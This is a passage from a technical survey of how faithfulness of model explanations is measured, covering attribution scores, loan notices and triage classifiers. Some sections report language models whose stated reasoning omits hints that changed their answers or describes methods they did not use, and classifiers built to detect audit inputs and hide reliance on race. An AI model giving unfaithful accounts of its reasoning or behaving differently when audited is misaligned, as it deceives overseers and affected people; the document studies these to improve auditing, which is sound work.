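Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that act together. In their loan model, a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of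 the factors named.

Suppose the applicant was 3.5 above the cutoff and the record of her credit use was wrong. Correcting that entry alone would have got her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it. Correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not have been enough.

Dividing a joint effect does avoid counting it in full for several factors. Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would change also misses any penalty that either of two problems is enough to trigger, because correcting one leaves the other in place. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. A lender could rank factors by Shapley value, then rerun the model with each factor corrected in turn and add any whose correction alone would have reversed the refusal.

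### Reasons that a language model writes

A template can print only sentences its author foresaw, so the author can attach a test to each one. A language model can instead write a free-form reason, for instance that a blood pressure of 68/40 in a clammy patient suggests shock and leaves little time. This is more informative than "because of low blood pressure", but it mixes statements about the classifier with statements about medicine, and a doctor can confirm only the medical ones.

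A model's explanation can describe a correct way to reach an answer without describing how the model reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

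Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not hold today, but the design is strong because the experimenters knew what had changed the answer.

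A list of words is easier to check than free text. Andreas Madsen, Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models which words had mattered, blanked out those words and had the same model classify the text again in a fresh conversation. Whether the explanations passed this test depended on the model and the task. However, the test can reject a word that was sufficient for the decision. If the "either" model named only low blood pressure, blanking it out would leave the decision unchanged, and the list would fail.

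A developer can also compute an attribution and have a language model turn it into prose. Software can then check that every feature mentioned was in the attribution and pushed the decision in the stated direction. It can't easily check a clause the model adds, such as "which suggests shock". For a notice with legal force, a fixed phrase seems safer, if someone has tested it against the decisions it will describe.

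### What readers do with confidence and reasons

An early experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared showing people a model's confidence with showing them feature attributions. Participants predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The first part had 72 participants across eight conditions. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when the confidence was high and less often when it was low. A second, smaller part showed attributions instead, which did not have the same effect.

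Yet showing the model's confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate. Overruling a low-confidence prediction can improve accuracy only if the person has information the model lacks. If the model is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases and a person working alone is also right in 60% of them, letting the person decide doesn't change the average accuracy. With so few participants per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

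Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance exam. People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Adding explanations to the displayed confidence did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

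Reasons can make people accept a model's answers more often without making people more accurate. In a made-up example, a model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Without reasons, people accept 70 of its 80 right answers and reject 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they are right 80 times. With reasons, they accept 76 of the right answers but reject only 4 of the wrong ones, so they are still right 80 times. They agree with the model on 92 questions instead of 80, and a user satisfaction survey would not show that their accuracy had stayed the same.

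Explanations from language models have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people that varied whether an answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when there were sources or the explanation contradicted itself. A five-word template reason has little room for a visible contradiction, so readers may not get that warning.

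The wording of an explanation can also change how confident readers are in the answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a language model's default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to express the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to the actual accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

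This remedy works only if the model's confidence is reliable, and readers are poor judges of that. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) found that people had difficulty noticing when a system was overconfident or underconfident. Telling them about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but they then relied on the system too little, and their decisions were no better. Recalibrating the confidence score before displaying it is probably more useful than adding a warning.

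All of these participants were deciding whether to accept an answer. A refused borrower has to decide what to check or change, and trusting the notice more won't help her if it points to the wrong entry. Researchers could test notices directly by giving people a loan file with one planted error and a refusal notice, then counting how many find the error. Repeating the test with "contributed most", "without this, we would have approved you" and "this alone was enough" would show whether readers notice the difference.

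## What a faithfulness score measures and why scores disagree

Software can check a listed reason against the model without human readers. It edits the note, runs the classifier again and turns the change in the output into a score. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and the same reason can be faithful by one score and unfaithful by another.

### Removing the named features, or keeping only them

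Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two best-known scores in *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark for rationales. If R is the rationale and s(x) is the probability of the predicted class on the full note x, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Both scores measure how far the model's probability falls for the class it predicted from the full note, even if it would predict a different class from the edited note. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the named features, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support the output, so a small fall is good. The name "sufficiency" is misleading because a higher score means that the features are less sufficient.

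Suppose the screen gives the one-word reason "A", low blood pressure, for the invented note that also mentions a seizure. The "either" model returns 0.99 for the full note, 0.97 without A and 0.97 with A alone. Each score is 0.02, which is very good for sufficiency and very bad for comprehensiveness. The "both" model returns 0.02 without A and 0.02 with A alone, so each score is 0.97, which is very bad for sufficiency and very good for comprehensiveness.

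We know exactly what each model returns for every version of the note, so there is no measurement error. The scores test different claims, and only one of those claims is true of each model. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives zero for both models, which hides the difference between them.

### Scores for rankings and weights

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking. To draw a deletion curve, the software deletes the features one at a time, from most to least important, as Brom did, and plots the probability after each step. If the probability falls early, the area under the curve is small, so a smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank note and restores the features in the same order. A larger area is better here because it means the probability rises early.

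If the ranking puts A before B, the deletion curve for the "either" model falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and then to 0.02. The insertion curve has the same values in reverse order.

| Score | Better if | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of "A" | Higher | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Sufficiency of "A" | Lower | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 0.74 | 0.26 |
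| Area under the insertion curve | Higher | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Putting B first would give the same areas because the two signs are interchangeable. No ranking can get a deletion area below 0.74 on the "either" model, so a poor score can come from the model rather than the ranking. Judging a ranking therefore requires comparing it with other rankings for the same model and note.

Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the attributions as numbers. It is the average of

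(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

where I is a change to the input and φ·I is the fall in the output that the attributions φ predict for that change. When the changes are deletions, φ·I is the sum of the attributions of the deleted features. Lower is better, and the claim is that these sums correctly predict what each deletion does.

The result depends on which deletions go into the average. For the "either" model, leave-one-out gives each sign 0.02 and Shapley values give each 0.485.

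| Deletions tested | Infidelity of leave-one-out | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One sign at a time | 0 | 0.216 |
| Both signs together | 0.865 | 0 |
| All three deletions, equally weighted | 0.288 | 0.144 |

Each method is perfect for one kind of deletion and wrong for the other, so whoever chooses the deletions also chooses the winner.

Faithfulness correlation tests a weaker claim. It deletes random feature groups of equal size and correlates each group's summed attributions with the fall in the output. Suppose the note also gives the day of the week, which the "either" model ignores. Deleting either sign alone lowers the probability by 0.02, and deleting the day doesn't change it. The leave-one-out values (0.02, 0.02, 0) and the Shapley values (0.485, 0.485, 0) both correlate perfectly with these falls, although the Shapley values of the signs are about 24 times as large.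 Without the day of the week, all the falls would be equal and the correlation would be undefined.

A rank correlation between weights and effects is an even weaker test, because it uses only their ranks. It tests only whether features with larger weights have larger effects.

### The three parts of a criterion

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all of these scores have the same structure. To build one, a researcher chooses which edited inputs to compare with the original, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a way to aggregate the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

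A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν,

where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation rule.

| Criterion | Comparison inputs | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The note without the rationale | Fall in the probability, larger is better | None, with one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in the probability, smaller is better | None, with one comparison |
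| Deletion curve | The note without its top 0, 1, 2, ... features | Remaining probability, smaller is better | Average |
| Insertion curve | The top 0, 1, 2, ... features alone | Probability, larger is better | Average |
| Infidelity | The note after each chosen change | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The note without random groups of features | Predicted and actual fall, as a pair | Correlation |

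Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The scheme covers only a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain the model.

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Their example is a model with four features that returns 1.00 when all are present. Deleting a single feature lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Three explanations put different pairs of features on top (the numbers here are rescaled to probabilities):

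| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The attributions that rank features 1 and 2 highest exactly match the effects of the four single deletions, so their infidelity is zero. But those two features alone give an output of only 0.05. Adding feature 1 raises the output by 0.60 when features 2 and 3 are present, but by only 0.05 when feature 2 is present alone. The model is otherwise ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

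Criteria could disagree because researchers mean different things by "faithful", because they agree on the meaning but test different claims, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains the disagreement among the eight criteria they studied. Each criterion checks a claim about the model against the model's outputs, but a list of features doesn't specify which claim to check. They conclude that the criterion must depend on how the explanation will be used, including what it is meant to explain, any rules that govern it and its purpose.

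A nurse who suspects that the blood pressure cuff slipped needs a comprehensiveness score, because she wants to know whether the decision depends on that reading. Ideally, the test replaces the reading with a corrected one instead of a blank. A hospital that wants to act as soon as one listed sign appears needs a sufficiency score. If people will read weights of 0.30 and 0.10 as "three times as important", the evaluation should test the sizes of the weights as well as their order.

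### Five rankings of the same words

Delaunay compared explanation methods on 100 inputs, drawn from ordinary sentence pairs and artificial triage notes, using the smallest of the audited models. A random ranking of the words served as a control. These are the results for the yes/no question of whether the patient needs immediate care:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
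|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.382 | 0.013 | 0.328 | 0.910 |
| LIME | 0.455 | −0.096 | 0.194 | 0.960 |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.422 | −0.108 | 0.211 | 0.932 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.445 | −0.124 | 0.180 | 0.956 |
| Random ranking | 0.052 | 0.366 | 0.643 | 0.604 |

LIME led on comprehensiveness and insertion, and the log-odds version of KernelSHAP led on sufficiency and deletion. The large differences hold on every score. All four methods are far better than a random ranking, and leave-one-out is the worst of the four. The rankings differ only for methods whose scores are close. LIME leads log-odds KernelSHAP by 0.010 on comprehensiveness and 0.004 on insertion, and Delaunay reports no significant difference in LIME's favour. In tests that pooled several models, log-odds KernelSHAP was significantly better than LIME on deletion.

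The same model also answered a three-way question about each triage note and two kinds of question about the sentence pairs. No method did best on all four scores for any of these three kinds of question.

| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, yes/no | LIME | KernelSHAP (log-odds) | KernelSHAP (log-odds) | LIME |
| Triage, three-way | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP |
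| Sentence pairs, yes/no | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP | Leave-one-out |
| Sentence pairs, three-way | KernelSHAP (log-odds) | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP (log-odds) | Leave-one-out |

On the sentence pairs, leave-one-out had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods but the best insertion score. It also had better sufficiency than LIME and log-odds KernelSHAP on both sentence-pair tasks. Delaunay writes that LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP consistently beat leave-one-out on sufficiency, which is true of the triage notes but not of the sentence pairs.

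### How sufficiency can be negative

A sufficiency of −0.124 means the selected words alone gave a probability 0.124 higher, on average, than the full note did. This happens when the rest of the note lowers the model's confidence, an effect Delaunay attributes to neutral filler and sentences about worried relatives.

Suppose a model gives the word "seizing" alone a 0.97 probability of being urgent, but gives the full note 0.90 because the note also says the patient feels much better now. The sufficiency of "seizing" is 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. A method gets the best sufficiency score by leaving out all the evidence against the decision.

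That is reasonable if the list is meant only to show that these words are enough for "urgent", but it is a fault if the reader takes the list to explain why the screen shows 90%. A related score, the prediction gap on unimportant features, adds random noise to the features outside the list and penalises any change in the output, up or down. It would therefore penalise a list that left out influential evidence against the decision.

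### List length, scale and confidence

The score for a two-word rationale can differ greatly from the score for a ten-word one. If the rationale for the invented note grows from "A" to "A, B", comprehensiveness becomes 0.97 and sufficiency becomes 0 for both models, so the scores no longer distinguish them. A rationale that contains the whole note always has a sufficiency of zero. Comparisons of scores should therefore use rationales of the same length.

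Delaunay averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over lists containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, rounding up. For a 40-word note, these lists have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 words. A hospital that displays two words would learn more from the two-word score alone than from the average of all five.

List length may also explain why LIME led on comprehensiveness but not on deletion. Both scores depend on how far the probability falls as words are removed. Comprehensiveness averages over five lists, four of which have eight words or fewer, while the deletion curve gives nearly equal weight to every length up to the full 40. The results would differ in this way if LIME chose the first few words slightly better and KernelSHAP ordered the rest better. Scoring each length separately would test this explanation.

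The ranking of methods can also depend on whether the score is measured in probability or log-odds. On the three-way triage question, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in probability (0.464, against 0.453 for KernelSHAP), but KernelSHAP had the highest in log-odds (2.868, against 2.811 for LIME). Whichever edit lowers a note's probability further also lowers its log-odds further, so the two scales always give the same ranking for one note and one list length. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged. Suppose two notes both start at 0.99. Deleting the words chosen by method A brings both notes down to 0.30, and deleting those chosen by method B brings them to 0.65 and 0.001. Method A has the larger average fall in probability (0.69 against 0.66), but method B has the larger average fall in log-odds (7.7 against 5.4), almost entirely because of the note that fell to 0.001.

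Effects are hard to see on the probability scale when a model is saturated, meaning its probability is very close to 1. Delaunay tested explanations of a model that was almost certain it had detected attempts to hijack an AI system. Deleting the words that log-odds KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the log-odds by 0.592 on average, compared with 0.246 for the probability version. From a starting probability of 0.99, those falls would lead to about 0.982 and 0.987, so both lists would look almost equally useless on the probability scale.

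A model's confidence also limits comprehensiveness, since a probability of 0.60 can't fall by more than 0.60. This makes it risky to compare scores between models. On a set of 24 inputs, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.592 for Tev1-4B and 0.392 for Clef-Flash-9B. The gap could arise because KernelSHAP explained Clef-Flash-9B less faithfully, because that model was less confident, or because its decision didn't change when a few words were missing, as with the "either" model.

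### How often scores agree on tabular data

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied two faithfulness scores to LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 data sets. Feature ablation is leave-one-out with the feature replaced by its average value. One score, the faithfulness estimate, measures how closely the attributions match the changes in the prediction when features are perturbed. The other, selectivity, measures how much of the prediction remains as features are removed in order of importance, so lower is better.

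They sorted the models into ten bands by predictive performance and averaged the scores within each. On cases that all the models classified correctly, feature ablation ranked first on both scores in nine of the ten bands. The method in second place usually differed between the two scores. KernelSHAP did better than LIME on the faithfulness estimate in all ten bands, while LIME did better on selectivity in eight. Most of those eight differences were tiny, and the largest was 0.033. Averages can hide differences in individual cases, so these figures don't show how often the two scores agree on a single explanation.

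Feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on the faithfulness estimate, while KernelSHAP's best average was 0.57. Pereira and colleagues point out that the method and the score rely on similar perturbations, which can raise the result. A method that measures single deletions will do well on a test of single deletions, just as leave-one-out had an infidelity of zero above. LIME's low scores may be partly due to its settings. It used a very narrow neighbourhood and only 200 altered inputs per explanation, even for a data set with 1,776 features.

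*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests the order of the feature weights separately from their sizes. Its models predict numbers (house values and wine ratings) instead of classes. In the order test, shifting the feature with the largest weight should move the prediction more than shifting the feature with the smallest. In the proportion test, the effects of the top two features should have roughly the same ratio as their weights.

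| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the order test | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Failed the proportion test | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Rank correlation of weights and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The same weights passed one test far more often than the other. The order test is easy because it compares only the two ends of the list, so random weights would pass about half the time. The rank correlation, which covers the whole list, was low for wine. A reader could usually trust that the top feature mattered more than the bottom one, but not that it mattered twice as much as the next. Between 26% and 33% of the features with almost no weight noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation when shifted.

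Not all of these failures are evidence against the explanation methods. The tests shift one feature by a fixed amount, while a Shapley value averages over many combinations of features, so SHAP can fail a test of something it isn't meant to measure. Spieker and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

### Different claims or bad instruments

Other researchers blame the scores themselves, and Shanklin and colleagues cite several of their studies. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Richard Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics to scores for image explanations and found that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Chun Sik Chan and colleagues (2022) compared scores by how often they preferred faithful explanations to random ones. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miquel Miró-Nicolau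 and colleagues (2025) concluded that some scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Steve Azzolin and colleagues (2025) doubted whether faithfulness was a sensible design goal for some models that classify networks.

Tomsett's finding fits either view, since even perfectly reliable scores will disagree if they measure different things. Telling the views apart requires holding the claim fixed and changing only how the test is run. A score is unreliable if its result then changes with new random samples or a different method of estimating the same quantity. If the result changes only when the claim does, Shanklin and colleagues are right.

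Some of the disagreement clearly comes from different claims. No number of reruns would remove the reversal between the "either" and "both" models. Delaunay also found that identical requests always returned identical outputs, so rerunning comprehensiveness for a given list and note would give the same number.

Other results look more like unreliability. Delaunay repeated the comparison, replacing each removed word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. On the yes/no question about sentence pairs, LIME had the worst sufficiency of the four methods with deletion (0.222) and the best with the placeholder (0.252). Few users would care whether a word was deleted or hidden, so a difference in claims doesn't explain the reversal well. But the four methods were within about 0.02 of each other both times, so the reversal may be mostly noise. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice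 of what replaces a feature is part of the claim or part of the measurement. For the nurse with the slipped cuff, it is part of the claim, because asking about a missing reading is different from asking about a normal one.

A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still not measure what it is supposed to, for instance because the model behaves oddly on notes with words removed. Finding such errors requires cases where the experimenter already knows the right answer, such as models that follow a planted rule.

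## Testing the faithfulness tests

Deleting "seizing" from the note about the 23-year-old woman leaves "The patient has been continuously for over five minutes". No nurse would type that, and the model's training data probably contained nothing like it. If the probability of "immediate" falls, the model may have relied on the seizure, or the broken grammar may have caused the drop. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves can't distinguish between these two explanations.

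The way software removes a word also changes the score. On the three-way question about sentence pairs, Delaunay deleted the words that log-odds KernelSHAP ranked highest, and the probability fell by 0.664 on average. It fell by only 0.598 when a mask symbol replaced each word. For randomly ranked words, masking instead of deleting increased the fall from 0.195 to 0.297, so KernelSHAP's lead over a random ranking shrank from 0.469 to 0.301. On all four kinds of question, the mask symbol lowered the score of every explanation method and raised that of the random ranking.

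According to Delaunay, the larger fall for random words suggests that the mask symbol itself disrupts the model, which was not pre-trained on it. This is a good argument against using the mask symbol, but deleting words may also disrupt the model. The figures don't show how much of the 0.664 is due to reliance.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) measured how much of a model's response appears only on partial inputs. Each test used two photographs of the same object against different backgrounds. Starting from the same blurred image, the software gradually revealed both photographs and recorded how far the model's outputs differed at each stage. When it revealed the same photographs to the same models patch by patch instead of all over at once, the total difference grew by about 80%, but the part that agreed in direction with the difference between the outputs for the complete photographs barely changed.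 The part from pairs whose complete photographs gave nearly the same output more than quadrupled.

Among pairs with almost no final difference, those extra responses helped to predict which ones would react to other kinds of background damage. This suggests that the model was fragile on those inputs, which is different from relying on the background in the complete photograph. You tested images and tabular data, so the effect could be larger or smaller for text.

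### Making partial inputs familiar

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR, a method that blanks out the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should lower this accuracy more. Several popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, the retrained model still classified more than 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A steep fall in accuracy without retraining can therefore come largely from the altered images being unfamiliar to the model.

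However, ROAR tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Suppose patients are urgent exactly when their blood pressure is low, half of all patients have low blood pressure, and a fast pulse correctly indicates whether blood pressure is low in 90% of patients. The hospital's model uses only blood pressure and is always right. Without the reading, its accuracy falls to 50%. A new model trained without the reading learns to use pulse and is right 90% of the time. ROAR would therefore record a loss of only 10 percentage points for the one feature that the hospital's model uses.

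Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because every ranking needs its own models. The retrained model can learn from the pattern of gaps, much as a predictor can learn a selector's code. Yao Rong and colleagues (2022) studied this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and proposed filling each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels and skipping the retraining.

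For text, a language model could fill the gap with realistic words, and the score could use the classifier's average output over many completions. The result then depends on a second model, which may restore the evidence the test was supposed to remove. For example, the invented "both" model requires both low blood pressure and a seizure. If the language model writes another low reading in 80% of its completions, the classifier's average output is 0.80. The comprehensiveness of low blood pressure is then 0.19 instead of 0.97, even though the decision depends entirely on it. Sarpong and Commey point out that conditioning on the remaining features keeps inputs close to real data but requires estimating how the features depend on one another.

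In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal recommend training the classifier on masked inputs. Partial notes then resemble the training data of the model that the hospital actually uses. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and it may lower accuracy on complete notes. It may also change which features the model relies on. If blood pressure is often masked during training, for example, the model is more likely to learn to use pulse.

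A hospital that buys a finished model can't fully retrain it. *F-Fidelity* (Xu Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs and limits how much of each input the test removes. This takes less compute than full retraining, but the copy may not behave like the original. Recalibrating the original on partial inputs avoids the need for a copy, but it can't restore the meaning of a sentence that has lost words.

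### Randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods without removing any features. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the attributions before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change in both cases, but some popular methods produced very similar maps, which mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

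In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld (2021) replied that some of these failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) described other problems with the checks. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and units that were strongly active there tend to keep a strong influence on the output, so even a perfect explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps can score very well.

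A method that ignores the model should fail these checks, but passing them is only weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that returned new random feature weights each time would pass. LIME and KernelSHAP will nearly always pass too, because they calculate their attributions from the model's outputs, and randomising the model changes those outputs.

### Models built to mislead

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that cause these two methods to produce misleading explanations. Each classifier contains a detector that distinguishes real records from the altered ones LIME and SHAP create. The classifier uses a forbidden feature, such as race, to decide on records that look real, and a harmless feature for those that look altered. Because nearly all the records they test are altered, LIME and SHAP can list the harmless feature as the reason for a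 discriminatory decision.

A deletion test can fail in the same way. Removing race from a refused application alters the record, so the classifier switches to its harmless rule. If that rule also refuses the applicant, race gets a comprehensiveness score near zero. This score appears to confirm the false explanation because both rely on altered records.

Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Preventing Deception with Explanation Methods Using Focused Sampling*, made the altered records more realistic so that a detector would have more trouble recognising them. Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, looked for signs that a model behaves differently on real and altered records. Either defence could fail against a better detector. An auditor can also use the same channel as customers to submit pairs of complete, realistic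 applications that differ only in the forbidden feature. Even a model that was not built to deceive, and so has no detector, can behave differently on altered records.

### Rules with a known answer

In Delaunay's 86 cases with planted code words such as "velvet", the right explanation is known in advance. Without the rule, the model gives "immediate" a probability below 0.02. Some rules use one code word, sometimes in capitals. Others use either of two words, any of three, or two that must occur together. In the remaining cases, the note contains a decoy that should not trigger the rule. Delaunay asked each model a three-way and a yes/no question about every case, for 172 answers per model.

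Delaunay kept only the answers that followed the rule, because otherwise a method would lose points for leaving out a word that the model did not use. The four larger models followed the rule in 88.4% to 96.5% of cases, far more often than the smallest.

With a single code word, deleting it lowered the probability from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and every method ranked it first. Redundant words were harder to find. These are the results when any of three words was enough:

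| Method | Planted words in the top three | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.643 | 0.444 | 0.256 | 0.895 |
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.440 | 0.213 | 0.866 |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 1.000 | 0.618 | 0.110 | 0.929 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.112 | 0.929 |
| Random ranking | 0.405 | 0.132 | 0.543 | 0.853 |

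The table shows how well both the methods and the scores work. Comprehensiveness and deletion area are clearly better for the two versions of KernelSHAP, which found every planted word, than for the other methods. Insertion area barely differs between them and the random ranking, because restoring one code word raises the probability and the other two add almost nothing. When either of two words was enough on its own, leave-one-out missed more than a quarter of the planted words, yet its insertion area was 0.921, compared with 0.927 for KernelSHAP.

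Researchers can also use planted rules to check claims about how words act together. For example, pairwise interactions identified the three-way "or" rule more often with log-odds than with probabilities.

These results come from only 28 answers. A method that succeeds 88% of the time would get all 28 right about once in 36 attempts, so a perfect score doesn't prove that KernelSHAP always finds the words. The random ranking was probably lucky, because chance would produce its average of 0.405 only if the notes had seven or eight words. Averaging many random rankings would give a fairer baseline.

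Delaunay also doesn't account for a gap in the number of answers. The stated rates of obedience for the four models in the comparison imply about 529 usable answers, but the results for the six kinds of rule add up to 148. If the missing answers were harder to explain, the published results are too favourable.

Lee and colleagues show how much such a test depends on the language model responding reliably to its trigger word. In a less reliable version of their model, the share of attribution that leave-one-out gave the trigger fell from 100% to 7.8%, and the share that KernelSHAP gave it fell from 13.5% to 1.3%. The five methods they tested ranked in the same order for both versions, so the ranking was more robust than the scores.

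A method that scores perfectly on planted rules still needs testing on real notes, because it may not explain ordinary decisions well. Deleting "velvet" makes a strange note normal, whereas deleting "seizing" makes a normal note strange, so planted cases largely avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Planted rules are also all-or-nothing and involve at most three words, while an ordinary decision may combine weak evidence from twenty. A method that fails on planted rules is still a poor choice for decisions that follow similar rules.

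### Human highlights as an answer key

For the ordinary sentence pairs in Delaunay's audit, three people had highlighted the words that justified the correct answer. Delaunay's answer key consisted of the words that at least two of them had highlighted. If the key had four words, a method's score was the share of its top four words that were in the key. The comparison included only pairs the model had classified correctly.

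| Method, three-way question | Match with highlighted words | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.591 |
| LIME | 0.575 | 0.663 |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.565 | 0.664 |
| Random ranking | 0.216 | 0.195 |

Leave-one-out matched the highlights best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods. Its two scores are identical by coincidence. The methods differed only slightly in how well they matched the highlights, but the same reversal occurred on the yes/no question and on both questions about the triage notes. For the triage notes, the answer key was the sentences containing clinical warning signs.

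Highlights show which words people consider good evidence, so comparing an explanation with them measures its plausibility. The smallest model classified only 63.7% of the triage notes correctly on the three-way question, so it wasn't using the words as a nurse would. If it used the word "emergency" in "presents to the emergency department", a faithful explanation should list that word, but that would lower its score. The triage key is also lenient because it counts every word in a warning sentence as correct. "Has been" scores as well as "seizing continuously", and a random ranking scored about a third.

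An image experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how an answer key can mislead. They trained networks to recognise shapes against textured backgrounds. When shape and background were unrelated, integrated gradients placed about 95% of the attribution inside the shape. When particular shapes usually came with particular backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%. In the second case the background helped predict the shape, so a faithful explanation should show the network's use of it. A test that used the shape as the answer key would instead score these explanations as worse.

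Highlights are still useful for finding suspect models. If a model is accurate but its explanations rarely match what experts would choose, it may have learned a shortcut, though only an experiment on the model can confirm this.

### Unit tests, metamorphic tests and stability scores

Lee and colleagues built networks by hand to test attribution methods on cases where the correct attributions are known, much as programmers use unit tests to check small pieces of software. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a network, had an average error of 62.9 on this test.

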